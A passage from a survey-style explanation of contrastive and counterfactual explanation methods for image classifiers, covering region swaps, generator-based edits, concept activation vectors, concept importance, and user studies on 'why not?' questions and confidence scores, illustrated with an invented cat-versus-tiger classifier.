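The pairs of regions made less sense, because only 20 per cent showed the same part of both birds. In one case the search replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the network itself evaluates every swap, but each swap creates a mixed grid of features that perhaps no real photograph could produce. The composite pictures in their paper only illustrate the swaps.

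### Swapping only matching parts

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the search to favour swaps between matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. A second network describes each cell, and cells that show the same part tend to get similar descriptions. The search then looks for the swap with the highest value of

log(probability of the foil) + 0.4 × log(probability that the two cells match)

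The second network learned from unlabeled photographs, so nobody had to mark the beaks and wings. The bird classifier was a poor substitute because it had learned to tell one species' beak from another's, whereas this task requires treating them as the same part.

They also let the search take patches from several distractor photographs, because the bird in any one photograph may be facing the wrong way or have a hidden wing. This made the search about ten times slower, so they tested swaps only for the best-matching 10 per cent of cell pairs. The table gives their results on the same 200 bird species, again with VGG-16.

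| Version of the search | Same part in both birds | Swaps needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original region swap | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The original method swapped matching parts only 8.3 per cent of the time here, compared with the 20 per cent Goyal and colleagues reported. The two studies chose their pairs of species and photographs differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even the full method swapped matching parts only about a third of the time.

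Matching leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so Vandenhende and colleagues argue that it doesn't make the explanations less faithful. Each swap is still faithful, but matching changes which swaps the user sees. If a network responds to a head where a wing should be, the original search is more likely to show this than the one that favours sensible pairs.

### Highlighting regions without searching

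Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid the search by combining three heatmaps of the query:

- an attribution map for the fact, which is high where the image supports the predicted class;
- a reversed attribution map for the foil, which is high where the image gives the foil little support;
- an attribution map for the confidence score, which is high in places that make the classifier confident.

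SCOUT multiplies the three maps and keeps the regions with the highest values. It then does the same for a photograph of the foil class, with the two classes swapped, and shows both photographs. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, it highlighted the throat and bill, which are white and yellow in one species and black in the other.

With VGG-16, SCOUT explained 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the region swap. It was also somewhat better at finding parts that distinguish the species. When foils were chosen to imitate an advanced user's questions, 64 per cent of the annotated parts in SCOUT's regions were distinctive, compared with 56 per cent for the region swap.

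Vandenhende and colleagues compared the methods and did not fully reproduce this advantage in accuracy. With VGG-16, SCOUT and a single region swap were about equally likely to pick a recognisable bird part. With the newer ResNet-50, SCOUT did so 43 per cent of the time and the region swap 61 per cent.

Wang and Vasconcelos call the results counterfactual explanations, but SCOUT never changes an image or checks whether swapping the regions would change the label. It is closer to the contrastive heatmaps described earlier, with a second photograph for comparison.

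### Letting a generator draw the new image

A generator is a network trained to produce images from a compact code. Editing the code instead of the pixels tends to keep the result realistic. In 2020, Wang and Vasconcelos wrote that these methods had only been used on simple pictures, such as digits and faces, because realistic images were so hard to produce. Later methods use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps. Those that search with gradients are slow, and several took over 30 seconds per image in a recent comparison.

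That comparison comes from Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large network that its developers have trained for general use, such as CLIP. Bender and colleagues' method, DiDAE, replaces the gradient search with a single edit:

1. The foundation model turns the photograph into a list of numbers.
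2. The program changes the list along one direction, which ideally corresponds to one property, such as blond hair. It stops at the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images.
3. A diffusion model draws an image from the edited list. It reuses a noise pattern recovered from the original photograph, which helps to preserve details such as pose and layout.
4. When engineers want to know which properties a classifier relies on, the classifier labels the new image. The edit counts only if the label changed and the foundation model confirms that the intended property moved the right way.

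To predict whether an edit will change the label, DiDAE divides the margin by the rate at which the edit reduces it. For the tabby's sofa this is 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33, the same fall from 2 to two thirds as before. DiDAE uses this number only as a check and usually takes a larger step, because small steps barely changed the image in the paper's tests, though very large ones made it unrealistic.

Many edits that were predicted to change the classifier's label failed to do so once the program had drawn them. In one test, the classifier had learned to recognise fireboats partly by their jets of water. Editing the water jet was predicted to change the label 444 times, but it did so for only 109 of the drawn images, and 92 of those passed the final check. Edits along another direction produced only 4 confirmed changes out of 309 predicted. A change in feature strengths that is predicted to turn "cat"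 into "tiger" may therefore not do so in an actual picture.

DiDAE produced 14 portraits per second in a test with a blond-hair classifier, while the strongest competing method, SCE, took about 50 seconds per portrait. SCE changed the label in a way that carried over to other models in 96.5 per cent of cases, against 58.9 per cent for DiDAE. However, Bender and colleagues warn that this measure doesn't distinguish meaningful edits from adversarial patterns that fool all the models, and they found that SCE often added masks and textures to faces.

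They therefore put more weight on whether the images can repair a faulty classifier. In the portraits used for training, hair colour almost always went together with sex, so the classifier learned to use sex as a shortcut. To repair it, they take images in which an edit changed only the sex, give them the original hair label and add them to the training data. The table shows roughly what share of the remaining error disappeared on new images in which the shortcut no longer worked.

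| Task | DiDAE | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| Blond hair | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| Tumour in a tissue image | 35.0% | 22.2% |

SCE's last two figures come from one run each, and DiDAE's tumour result varied by about 10 points between runs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also found that repair with counterfactual images was the most consistently effective of the methods it tested. Bender helped to develop that repair method and is an author of both papers, so this finding isn't independent support.

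DiDAE also found a real case like the sofa example. A classifier that separated freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view down the railway tracks, and labelled some images of empty track "freight car". Repairing the classifier raised its average accuracy across the groups of photographs from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. The evidence is thin, though, because the classifier had got only 2 of 45 photographs with tracks wrong before the repair.

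### When the generator changes something else

The railway example also shows the main drawback of using a generator. Bender and colleagues report that edits meant to add tracks often redrew the whole scene. DiDAE's final check confirms that the tracks property changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. If the car disappeared too, its absence may have contributed to the new label.

The same could happen to the tabby. Suppose the program requests half as much sofa from the generator, and most of the striped cats without sofas in the generator's training data were tigers. The generator might lower the sofa strength from 2 to 1 but also raise the stripe strength from 1 to 2. Tiger would then lead by 0.5, and the user would see a convincing image with less sofa and a new label. But halving the sofa alone would have left cat ahead by 0.5, and the extra stripes came from the generator's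 training data rather than from the classifier.

A generator can also hide what a classifier relies on. If the classifier responds to a faint pattern that the generator can't produce, none of the generated images will show it. Realistic images are easier for people to interpret, but their realism doesn't make them a more accurate guide to what the classifier uses.

One precaution is to measure every feature in the new image, then undo the unintended changes one at a time, running the classifier again after each. This is easy with three named features, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a real photograph.

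### Valid, close, sparse and plausible

A good counterfactual should be valid, meaning the classifier labels it as the foil. It should be close to the original, and sparse, meaning it changes only a few things. It should also be plausible, meaning it could exist.

These requirements often conflict:

- **Closeness and plausibility.** The closest image with a new label is often an adversarial one. DiDAE gets more visible and realistic changes by moving further than necessary.
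- **Closeness and sparsity.** By straight-line distance, the tabby's closest counterfactual changes both the sofa and the stripes, while the sparsest ones change only one of them.
- **Sparsity and plausibility.** In the bird experiments, favouring matching parts raised the number of swaps needed. In real life, some things also change together. Wachter and colleagues suggest combining a change in income with a change of career, so that the result describes a realistic situation.
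- **Validity and sparsity.** Bender and colleagues found that if a classifier relies on two features about equally, changing only one of them may leave the other strong enough to keep the original label.

A counterfactual can be implausible even when the model uses only a few variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The search returned impossible race codes such as 0.3 and −1.0. Restricting race to 0 or 1 fixed that, but the search then gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. The grades returned to a normal range only after they adjusted the distance measure for how much each variable usually varies.

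Even when all four requirements are met, many answers may be equally good. Suppose that stripe strength varies 1.5 times as much as sofa strength, and that the distance measure adjusts for this. Lowering the sofa strength to 0.67 is then exactly as large a change as raising the stripe strength to 3, and so is every mixture of the two, such as a sofa strength of 1.33 and a stripe strength of 2. All of these changes tie for the smallest, and which one the user sees may depend on where the search started.

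Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. A single one can show that a decision depends on something, but not that it depends on nothing else. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that race affected their predictions. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but that doesn't show that race had no effect on their predictions. A user told only that stronger stripes would have made the tabby a "tiger" might conclude that the classifier tells cats from tigers much as a person would, without learning that its answer also depends on the sofa.

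## Naming the concepts that separate two classes

Even a contrastive heatmap that highlights the tabby's head doesn't show whether the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the stripes mattered, because these features occupy the same pixels. The map can also leave the head blank when the effects of features there cancel out, as they would if the ears added 1.0 to the margin of cat over tiger and the stripes on the forehead took 1.0 away.

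*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes where a model focused from what it focused on. Explanations in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can name or recognise, are meant to show what the model focused on. In a real network, the first step is to find which pattern of numbers in the late layers corresponds to a concept such as stripes.

### Directions learned from labelled examples

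One approach starts with a name and looks for a matching direction inside the network. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and it has three steps:

1. A person collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a comparison set, usually of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets as far as a chosen layer, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called activations.
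3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the side with the stripes.

The next step is to measure how a class's output changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class's output) · (concept vector)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebra would mean that a small change towards stripes raises the zebra output in 90 per cent of zebra pictures.

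In the invented classifier, the stripes vector represents one unit of stripes and no other feature. Moving along it raises the cat logit by 0.5 and the tiger logit by 1.5 in every photograph, so stripes get the maximum TCAV score of 1 for both classes. Someone who asked "why cat rather than tiger?" could wrongly conclude that the tabby's stripes helped. Applying the same vector to the cat-minus-tiger logit margin gives −1.0, which correctly shows that stripes favor tiger over cat.

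The vector also depends on the comparison pictures. If the striped pictures were mostly taken outdoors and the comparison pictures mostly indoors, the vector might combine one unit of stripes with minus half a unit of sofa. Its sensitivities would then be 0 for cat, 1.75 for tiger and −0.5 for dog, which would falsely suggest both that stripes don't affect the cat logit and that they lower the dog logit.

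Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem in practice with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Their linear classifiers for medical concepts were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time when the comparison pictures were random. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised this to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then positively similar only to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared a comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores.

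Vectors for the same concept can also give different results at different layers. In a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, linear classifiers detected stripes with over 96 per cent accuracy at every layer tested. Scores from a late layer indicated that stripes favoured tiger and leopard, while scores from earlier layers showed no evidence that stripes affected either class. Layers usually agreed, with an average score of 0.868 over 6 classes and 16 concepts, on a scale from 0 (the layers split evenly) to 1 (they all agree). But 14 per cent of the class and concept combinations scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

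A vector can also mix its concept with a second one, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles were red, and trained a network on them. Red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour had nothing to do with that class. The network had correctly labelled all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The vector for red apparently partly represented "triangle" as well.

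They recommend computing vectors at several layers and checking whether the vectors for related concepts are as similar as expected. They also recommend mapping which parts of the picture a vector depends on, because if the stripes in all the example pictures are on the left, the resulting vector can represent "stripes on the left".

### Models that predict concepts first

Like the invented classifier, a concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and then predicts the class from them, so it doesn't need to search for a direction. The user can read the concepts, change one, and see whether the predicted class changes.

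*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a knee X-ray. The model predicts a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and labels the arthritis grade 2. If the user sets bone spurs to "absent", the label stays at grade 2. The counterfactual for grade 1 keeps the bone spurs and removes the narrow joint space, so the narrow joint space is the answer to "why not grade 1?".

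With an ordinary bottleneck model, the user has to find such a counterfactual by trial and error. Dominici and colleagues train their model to generate a second list of concepts that leads to a requested class, with a penalty that keeps this list close to the first. A doctor who knows the correct grade can also enter it, and the model proposes which concepts it got wrong.

They report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks and existing bottleneck models. They also found that training the counterfactual generator together with the classifier made the classifier rely on fewer important concepts. The explanation is simpler partly because the model itself has changed. A developer may welcome that, but it doesn't help someone who needs to understand a classifier already in use.

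Reading the class off named concepts doesn't guarantee that the names are right, either, because an ordinary network still predicts the concepts. Raman and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, found that some bottleneck models predict concepts using information far from the object concerned. A model could therefore predict "bone spurs" because of a mark elsewhere on the X-ray. Changing that entry would show how it affects the grade, but not that the prediction came from the wrong part of the image.

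### Directions extracted without labels

The other approach finds recurring patterns first and leaves the naming until later. Non-negative matrix factorisation starts with a table A of activations, with a row for each picture (or crop of a picture) and a column for each late feature. It looks for two smaller tables, neither containing negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to A:

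A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, defined as a fixed combination of late features. Each row of U gives how much of each concept is in one picture. Because the method allows no negative numbers, it can only build a picture's activations by adding concepts, never by cancelling one with another.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with a similar purpose. Its first half turns the activations into a list of numbers, often longer than the original list, and its second half approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises rebuilding errors and the use of many non-zero numbers at once, so only a few active entries describe each picture. Each entry has its own direction in the activations, which serves as a candidate concept. The directions come from many kinds of pictures together, so one set of directions can serve all the classes.

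Both methods work without anyone deciding in advance that stripes or sofas matter, so they may find patterns nobody thought to test. But they don't name these patterns, which may not correspond to properties people would recognise.

### Contrastive concept importance

Once a classifier's activations have been divided into concepts, the logit margin can be divided among them as well. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do this for ImageNet classes. Their method works as follows:

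1. Take the activations in the penultimate layer for images of the fact class, such as beagle, and factorise them into 10 concepts.
2. For the photograph to be explained, find the non-negative amounts u₁ to u₁₀ of these concepts that best rebuild its activations.
3. Feed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network and compute the logit margin M of the fact over the foil.
4. Divide M among the concepts with integrated gradients, a method that follows the gradient from a starting point, here zero of every concept, to the actual amounts.

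The contrastive importance of concept i is

CCIᵢ = uᵢ × (average of ∂M/∂uᵢ along the path from 0 to u)

The symbol ∂M/∂uᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes as the amount of concept i increases. If the remaining calculation is a single weighted sum, this rate is constant, and the formula reduces to the amount of the concept times its effect per unit. The concept favours the fact if the result is positive and the foil if it is negative.

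Ordinary concept rankings often lack this sign. CRAFT, an earlier method that Visser and colleagues build on, scores each concept by how much varying it changes a class's output, and these scores are never negative. They can show that a concept is important for the beagle class, but not whether it helps to tell a beagle from anything else.

Each importance score also splits into two parts, P and Q. P is the concept's contribution to the fact's logit, and Q is its contribution to the foil's logit with the sign reversed, so Q is positive when the concept lowers the foil's logit.

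Suppose a factorisation of the invented classifier's activations produced only two concepts, "pet on a sofa" and "striped animal". One unit of "pet on a sofa" contains one unit each of "whiskers and fur" and "sofa", and one unit of "striped animal" contains one unit each of "whiskers and fur" and "stripes". The best fit to the tabby uses 1.67 units of "pet on a sofa" and 0.67 of "striped animal".

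| Concept | Support for cat (P) | Suppression of tiger (Q) | Importance (P + Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet on a sofa | 4.17 | −1.67 | +2.50 |
| Striped animal | 1.33 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| Total | 5.50 | −3.67 | +1.83 |

Both concepts raise the cat logit, so both would count in favour of "cat" in an ordinary explanation. But "striped animal" raises the tiger logit more, so it is evidence for tiger in this comparison.

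The total is 1.83 rather than the tabby's margin of 2.0 because the two concepts can't exactly reproduce the tabby's feature strengths of 2, 1 and 2. They give 2.33, 0.67 and 1.67 instead. Visser and colleagues warn about the same loss in real networks, so they are hesitant to use the full magnitude of their scores. The signs and the order of the concepts are safer to use.

A concept that is missing from the photograph gets a score of zero, because its amount equals the starting point. The bold stripes that the tabby lacks therefore can't be part of the method's answer to "why not tiger?" The foil's distinctive properties may not have a concept of their own if all 10 concepts come from images of the fact class, as they do in these experiments. Visser and colleagues propose testing shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders.

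### Beagle against English foxhound

The beagle and the English foxhound are similar hounds, and the ResNet50 network that Visser and colleagues tested confused them relatively often. Concept 2, one of the 10 beagle concepts, got a strongly negative score, so it counted towards foxhound even though it came from pictures of beagles. Concept 9 was among the most important for beagle in general, but much less important for separating the two breeds.

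The split into P and Q explains how this can happen. Several concepts strongly raised both the beagle and foxhound logits, so most of their effect cancelled in the margin. These concepts apparently represented properties of hounds, or of dogs in general. The network confused the Rhodesian ridgeback with the beagle less often. For that pair, several of the same concepts raised the beagle logit but hardly raised the ridgeback logit, or slightly lowered it, so more concepts helped to separate the breeds. Visser and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why the network confuses one pair more than the other.

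A further experiment supports the idea that much of the evidence was shared. They altered the two highest-ranked concepts for a pair of classes and compared the change in that pair's margin with the change in the margin of a broader group over everything else, such as dogs over non-dogs. The score was

change in the pair's margin / (change in the pair's margin + change in the group's margin)

A score near 0.5 means the two changes were about equal. When beagle was compared with foxhound, the score was lower for close groups such as dogs and carnivores than for broader ones, because changing the concepts also changed the evidence for a dog. The score tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the beagle, and tests with 12 fact classes showed the same general pattern.

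### Deleting the concepts

To check whether the rankings matched what the network computed, Visser and colleagues deleted concepts in two ways and measured the margin again. The first method sets a concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations from the other concepts. The second removes only the part of the original activations that lies along the concept's direction, which avoids the errors of a full reconstruction.

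The two kinds of deletion can change the margin by different amounts. Setting "pet on a sofa" to zero lowers the tabby's rebuilt margin by 2.5, its score in the table. Removing the concept's direction from the original strengths takes away all the whiskers, fur and sofa, leaving only the stripes, and lowers the margin by 3.0. The amounts differ because both concepts contain whiskers and fur, so removing one direction also removes part of the other concept. Both tests show that the concept favours cat.

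Visser and colleagues tested their ranking on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by deleting two concepts at a time and measuring how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. They call the result lift after subtracting how far the margin moved when they chose the two concepts at random or from the ordinary ranking for the class. Their ranking beat random choice, and its clearest gain over the ordinary ranking came from the concepts that favoured the foil.

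This last result is useful but unsurprising, because the ordinary ranking has no sign and was not designed to find a beagle concept that favours foxhound. Concepts that strongly favour beagle over foxhound are likely to rank high for beagle anyway, which leaves less room for improvement. The test also covers only one network, and it measures whether the concepts change the margin but not whether people can tell what the concepts are.

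### Putting names to directions

All of the invented concept's +2.50 comes from the sofa, since whiskers and fur don't affect the margin of cat over tiger. The name "pet on a sofa" sounds reasonable, but it would probably lead a user to think the pet contributed to the classifier's choice of cat.

People usually name an extracted concept by looking at the picture crops in which it is strongest. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, describe how this can mislead in a network that marks tumours in tissue images. The crops for several concepts seemed to show whole islands of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. But when a program generated new images to match the same concepts, they showed the edges of cell clusters, each facing a particular way. Someone who saw only the crops could easily have named a concept after the whole island instead of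 its left edge.

The number of concepts can also be a problem. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (Schmid, Finzel and Kaidashova, 2025) presents a method for explaining why a network labels one picture "teapot" and not "vase". The method finds the most similar vase picture, lists the relevant concepts for both pictures and discards those that occur in both. It compares two photographs instead of two logits for the same photograph, and the explanation can include what the teapot lacks as well as what it has.

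A person asked why an object belongs to one class rather than another might answer "because it has a spout". Schmid and colleagues' explanations contained a median of about 17 concepts, even when limited to the most relevant ones, which together accounted for a quarter of the total relevance. When limited to the least relevant concepts, they contained a median of about 100. Each concept is a single unit in one layer of the network, and naming it is optional, so most users would still have to do a good deal of work to interpret the explanations.

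### Concepts that would correct a mistake

When a classifier is wrong, the correct label is a natural foil. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a zebra that a network labelled "African hunting dog". The method searches for concepts that would have corrected the label if the picture had contained more or less of them. For the zebra, the result was more stripes and less of concepts such as polka dots.

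This is a counterfactual in the activations instead of the pixels. The program starts from a bank of concept activation vectors and looks for weights w, one for each concept, that minimise

loss for the correct label + 0.1 × (sum of the sizes of the weights) + 0.01 × (overall length of w)

The first term is the classifier's loss after the program adds the weighted concept vectors to the picture's activations, so it falls as the correct label becomes more probable. The other two terms keep the changes small and few. Abid and colleagues also limit each weight so that the program can't add a concept that is already present, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than occurs in the training pictures.

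These limits matter when a classifier relies on two cues for the same class. Abid and colleagues trained a network on images in which half the dog pictures contained water and the other half a bed. When the network misclassified a dog that was already in water, a simpler version of the method still gave a lack of water as a reason. With the limits in place, the score for water dropped.

Without the sofa, the invented classifier mislabels the tabby as "tiger". Removing the cat's stripes completely would only produce a tie, while adding a sofa with a strength above 0.67 would restore "cat". The counterfactual correctly traces the mistake to the missing sofa.

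To test whether the method finds such dependencies, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal and deliberately gave each network one flaw. For one network, for example, every training picture of a dog contained snow. They then took misclassified pictures of the affected animal without the planted concept and checked whether that concept was among the top three explanations.

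| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% |
| CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method | 73% |
| Abid and colleagues, testing one concept at a time | 91% |
| Abid and colleagues, full method | 95% |

The full method named the concept only 4 per cent of the time on a control network without the planted flaw. This is good evidence that the method was responding to the flaw and not just to the absence of snow in the pictures.

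It also suggested a plausible cause for errors in a classifier of skin conditions. The training data for allergic contact dermatitis had 259 pictures of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of dark skin. In 23 of the 24 dark-skin test pictures of this condition that the model got wrong, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose reduction would have helped most to correct the prediction.

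The explanations can only use concepts in the bank. Abid and colleagues started with 170 concepts for natural images and kept the 168 that a linear classifier could detect with at least 70 per cent accuracy. When they left the planted concept out of the bank, the method returned similar concepts or ones that often appeared alongside it. These can be useful hints to an engineer who knows that the bank may be incomplete, but a user could easily mistake them for the cause.

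### The smallest sets that keep or change a label

A single concept may be too weak to change a label when another provides enough evidence by itself. In a May 2026 paper, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), the search therefore covers sets of concepts. It looks for two kinds of minimal set:

- An abductive explanation is enough to keep the label when the program erases every other concept.
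- A contrastive explanation changes the label when the program erases its concepts and keeps the rest.

A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. Abductive explanations are like pertinent positives, but made of concepts instead of image regions. For the tabby, they are the sofa with either of the other two features, while the sofa alone is a contrastive explanation. (This use of "contrastive" doesn't involve a foil chosen by the user, since a change to any other label counts.)

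Every set of concepts that keeps the label must share at least one concept with every set whose erasure changes it. Otherwise, erasing the second set would leave the first intact, and the label would have to both stay the same and change. One of the search programs uses this connection to find both kinds of set together.

Testing every combination is impossible with the 150 to 300 concepts used here, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. They report evidence for this assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. The tabby's whiskers and fur alone leave cat and tiger tied. If they favoured cat even slightly, they would be enough for the label "cat", yet restoring the stripes would change it to "tiger". The assumption is most doubtful for concepts that favour a competing class.

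The concept vectors were obtained using CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Captions that mention a concept give a direction in CLIP's activations, and a learned linear map connects CLIP's activations to the classifier's. Nobody has to collect pictures of each concept, such as stripes, but the explanation now depends on the map as well.

A single picture can have hundreds of minimal sets, but a few sets often cover most pictures. In each of the four groups of pictures that Canizales and colleagues discuss in detail, such as correctly labelled cars, five or fewer sets covered every picture with at least one of their three erasure methods. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more pictures than larger sets did.

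Some of the sets look sensible, such as "harbour" for a ship or "forest" for a deer, but others do not. When CLIP itself served as the classifier, one of the most widely applicable sets for ships was boat, sausage, wreck and sea, and those for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal". The direction obtained from captions about sausages may respond to some other property of ships, so this result does not show that the classifier detects sausages in pictures of ships. Canizales and colleagues raise a similar doubt about VGG19, another of their classifiers, whose explanations contained more irrelevant concepts. They think the linear map may be at fault rather than the classifier's own reasoning.

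The method of erasing concepts can also affect the result. One of the three methods first rebuilds the activations from a small number of concepts. For VGG19, the rebuilding alone often changed the label, so Canizales and colleagues dropped this method for that network. Otherwise, they would have attributed those changes to the erased concepts.

### From activations back to pictures

Deleting, adding and erasing concepts are interventions, in which an experimenter changes the activations and reruns the rest of the network. If removing a direction changes the label from "beagle" to "English foxhound", the later part of the network depends on that direction for that picture. A correlation between the direction and the label would not establish this.

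But the intervention doesn't show that the direction is named correctly, or that any real photograph could produce the altered activations. An unchanged label also doesn't show that a concept was unused, since the tabby keeps its label even without its whiskers and fur.

Herdt and Otero Baguer returned to pictures for the test. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they extracted six concepts that supported the class and found a picture crop to represent each one. They stacked the six crops into a single image and gave it to the network. To make the test harder, they took crops only from pictures that the network had not assigned to the class. For "basketball", the crops came from pictures labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, and the network labelled the combined image "basketball".

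With a ResNet50 network and concepts from its last convolutional layer, this worked for 710 of the 1,000 classes. With concepts from an earlier layer, it worked for 300. For a version of the network trained to resist adversarial changes, it worked for 429 classes with the last layer. The result suggests that the crops often contained what the network needed for the label. It also shows that the network can classify a stack of unrelated fragments as a basketball. Herdt and Otero Baguer note that their method could be used to create adversarial images.

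The evidence from the 710 classes covers only explanations of one class at a time. To explain contrasts, Herdt and Otero Baguer trained a linear classifier to separate the activations that support two classes. They used the direction perpendicular to the boundary to extract six concepts favouring one class over the other. They tested this direction by moving pictures' activations along it, from one class towards the other. The label changed to the intended class for 34.3 per cent of randomly chosen pairs with the ordinary ResNet50, and for 79.5 per cent with the adversarially trained version. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of ten step sizes for each pair.

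Herdt and Otero Baguer's comparison of two sled dogs, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, shows what a contrast can add to single-class explanations. The single-class explanations for both breeds consisted mostly of similar noses, eyes and ears. The network mislabelled the combined image for malamute, giving "Eskimo dog" a probability of 0.37 and malamute only 0.14. When they extracted concepts that favoured malamute over husky, the malamute probability rose to 0.50 for the new image. Three of the six new concepts appeared to show dogs' feet on grass, grass alone and the tops of people's heads.

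Neither grass nor a person's head is a feature of a malamute, so they tested the effect of heads by editing the pictures themselves. They pasted a person into the corner of 60 pictures that the network had labelled "husky". To control for what the person covered up, they also pasted a black patch of the same shape into the same pictures.

| Pictures labelled "husky" | Average husky probability | Average malamute probability |
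|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch added | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The person raised the malamute probability and the black patch did not. This is better evidence for the name "people" than a deletion in the activations could be. But all 60 pictures contained the same person, cut from a picture the network had labelled "malamute", so the person's clothing or some other detail of the cut-out might have caused the change. Pasting in several different people would help to rule that out.

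## What users ask, and what a displayed confidence score does for them

When a label surprises users, they ask why it appeared and whether to rely on it. Experiments suggest that a confidence score, such as 82 per cent, partly answers the second question.

### Where "why not?" stands among the questions

In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (not Tim Miller, who wrote the survey of explanation) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their AI products wanted to know. They first drew up a question bank, longer and more systematic than the six questions on DARPA's slide, and put its nine categories on six cards. The interviewees went through the cards, described which questions had come up, and ranked the cards if there was time.

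| Card | What a user of the invented classifier might ask | What the designers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Why, why not | Why cat? Why not tiger? | Often ranked at the top, and came up for every product |
| What if, how to be that, how to still be this | What would make this a "tiger"? How much could change before "cat" did? | Not ranked high, with only three examples from users |
| Performance | How often is it right? | Repeatedly ranked at the bottom |
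| Input | What pictures did it learn from? | Mattered most when people were starting to use a system |
| Output | What should I do with this label? | Frequent, and mostly about how to use the output |
| How | What does it look for in general? | Mattered most to people who check or adjust the system |

Because "why?" and "why not?" shared a card, the ranking doesn't show which users cared about more. The designers' comments suggest the contrast was important. Users tended to ask about a particular output when it surprised them, and designers complained that the available tools could answer "why?" but not "why not the result I expected?". One designer had tried LIME, a popular attribution method, on sales predictions. It could attribute a poor forecast to a garment's boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold.

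Her question is counterfactual, so the low rank of the counterfactual card seems odd. Few commercial products offered counterfactual explanations at the time, and Liao and colleagues note that people may ask for more once they know what is possible. Several designers saw uses for these explanations, such as letting a supply-chain manager try out different scenarios.

The low rank of performance surprised the researchers. Designers hesitated to display accuracy figures because lay users find them hard to interpret, accuracy on test data may not match what users experience, and users have to check the output anyway. They also criticised confidence scores. One said users struggled to tell whether a score meant "can I trust it?", and another called 67 per cent confidence "a stupid and hard to use metric", because people don't attach percentages to what they tell each other. Users apparently wanted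 to know whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose and what kind of mistakes it made. For example, doctors looking for tumours would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one.

The bank covered 124 of the 170 user questions that came up in the interviews. Some of the others were about how a system would change over time, what a term meant, or what had happened to other users. All the questions are second-hand, since the designers were speaking for their users. The designers worked for one company, mostly on products for high-stakes tasks, where people may want explanations more than usual.

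### Bird-watchers who wanted a percentage

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In a survey based on Liao and colleagues' question bank, participants were curious about practically everything.

This curiosity was shallow. Half the participants said they wouldn't go far out of their way to find the answers. One said that questions such as "why?" and "why not?" would never have occurred to them, and another preferred not to "ruin the mystique". A survey that lets people select every option is therefore weak evidence of what they need.

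Participants gave more definite answers when the conversation turned to using the app. All 20 wanted practical information, and eight asked to see the app's confidence. Without a percentage, one of them said, "I just don't have a gauge of how correct it is". The eight asked for this before the researchers had shown them any sample explanations.

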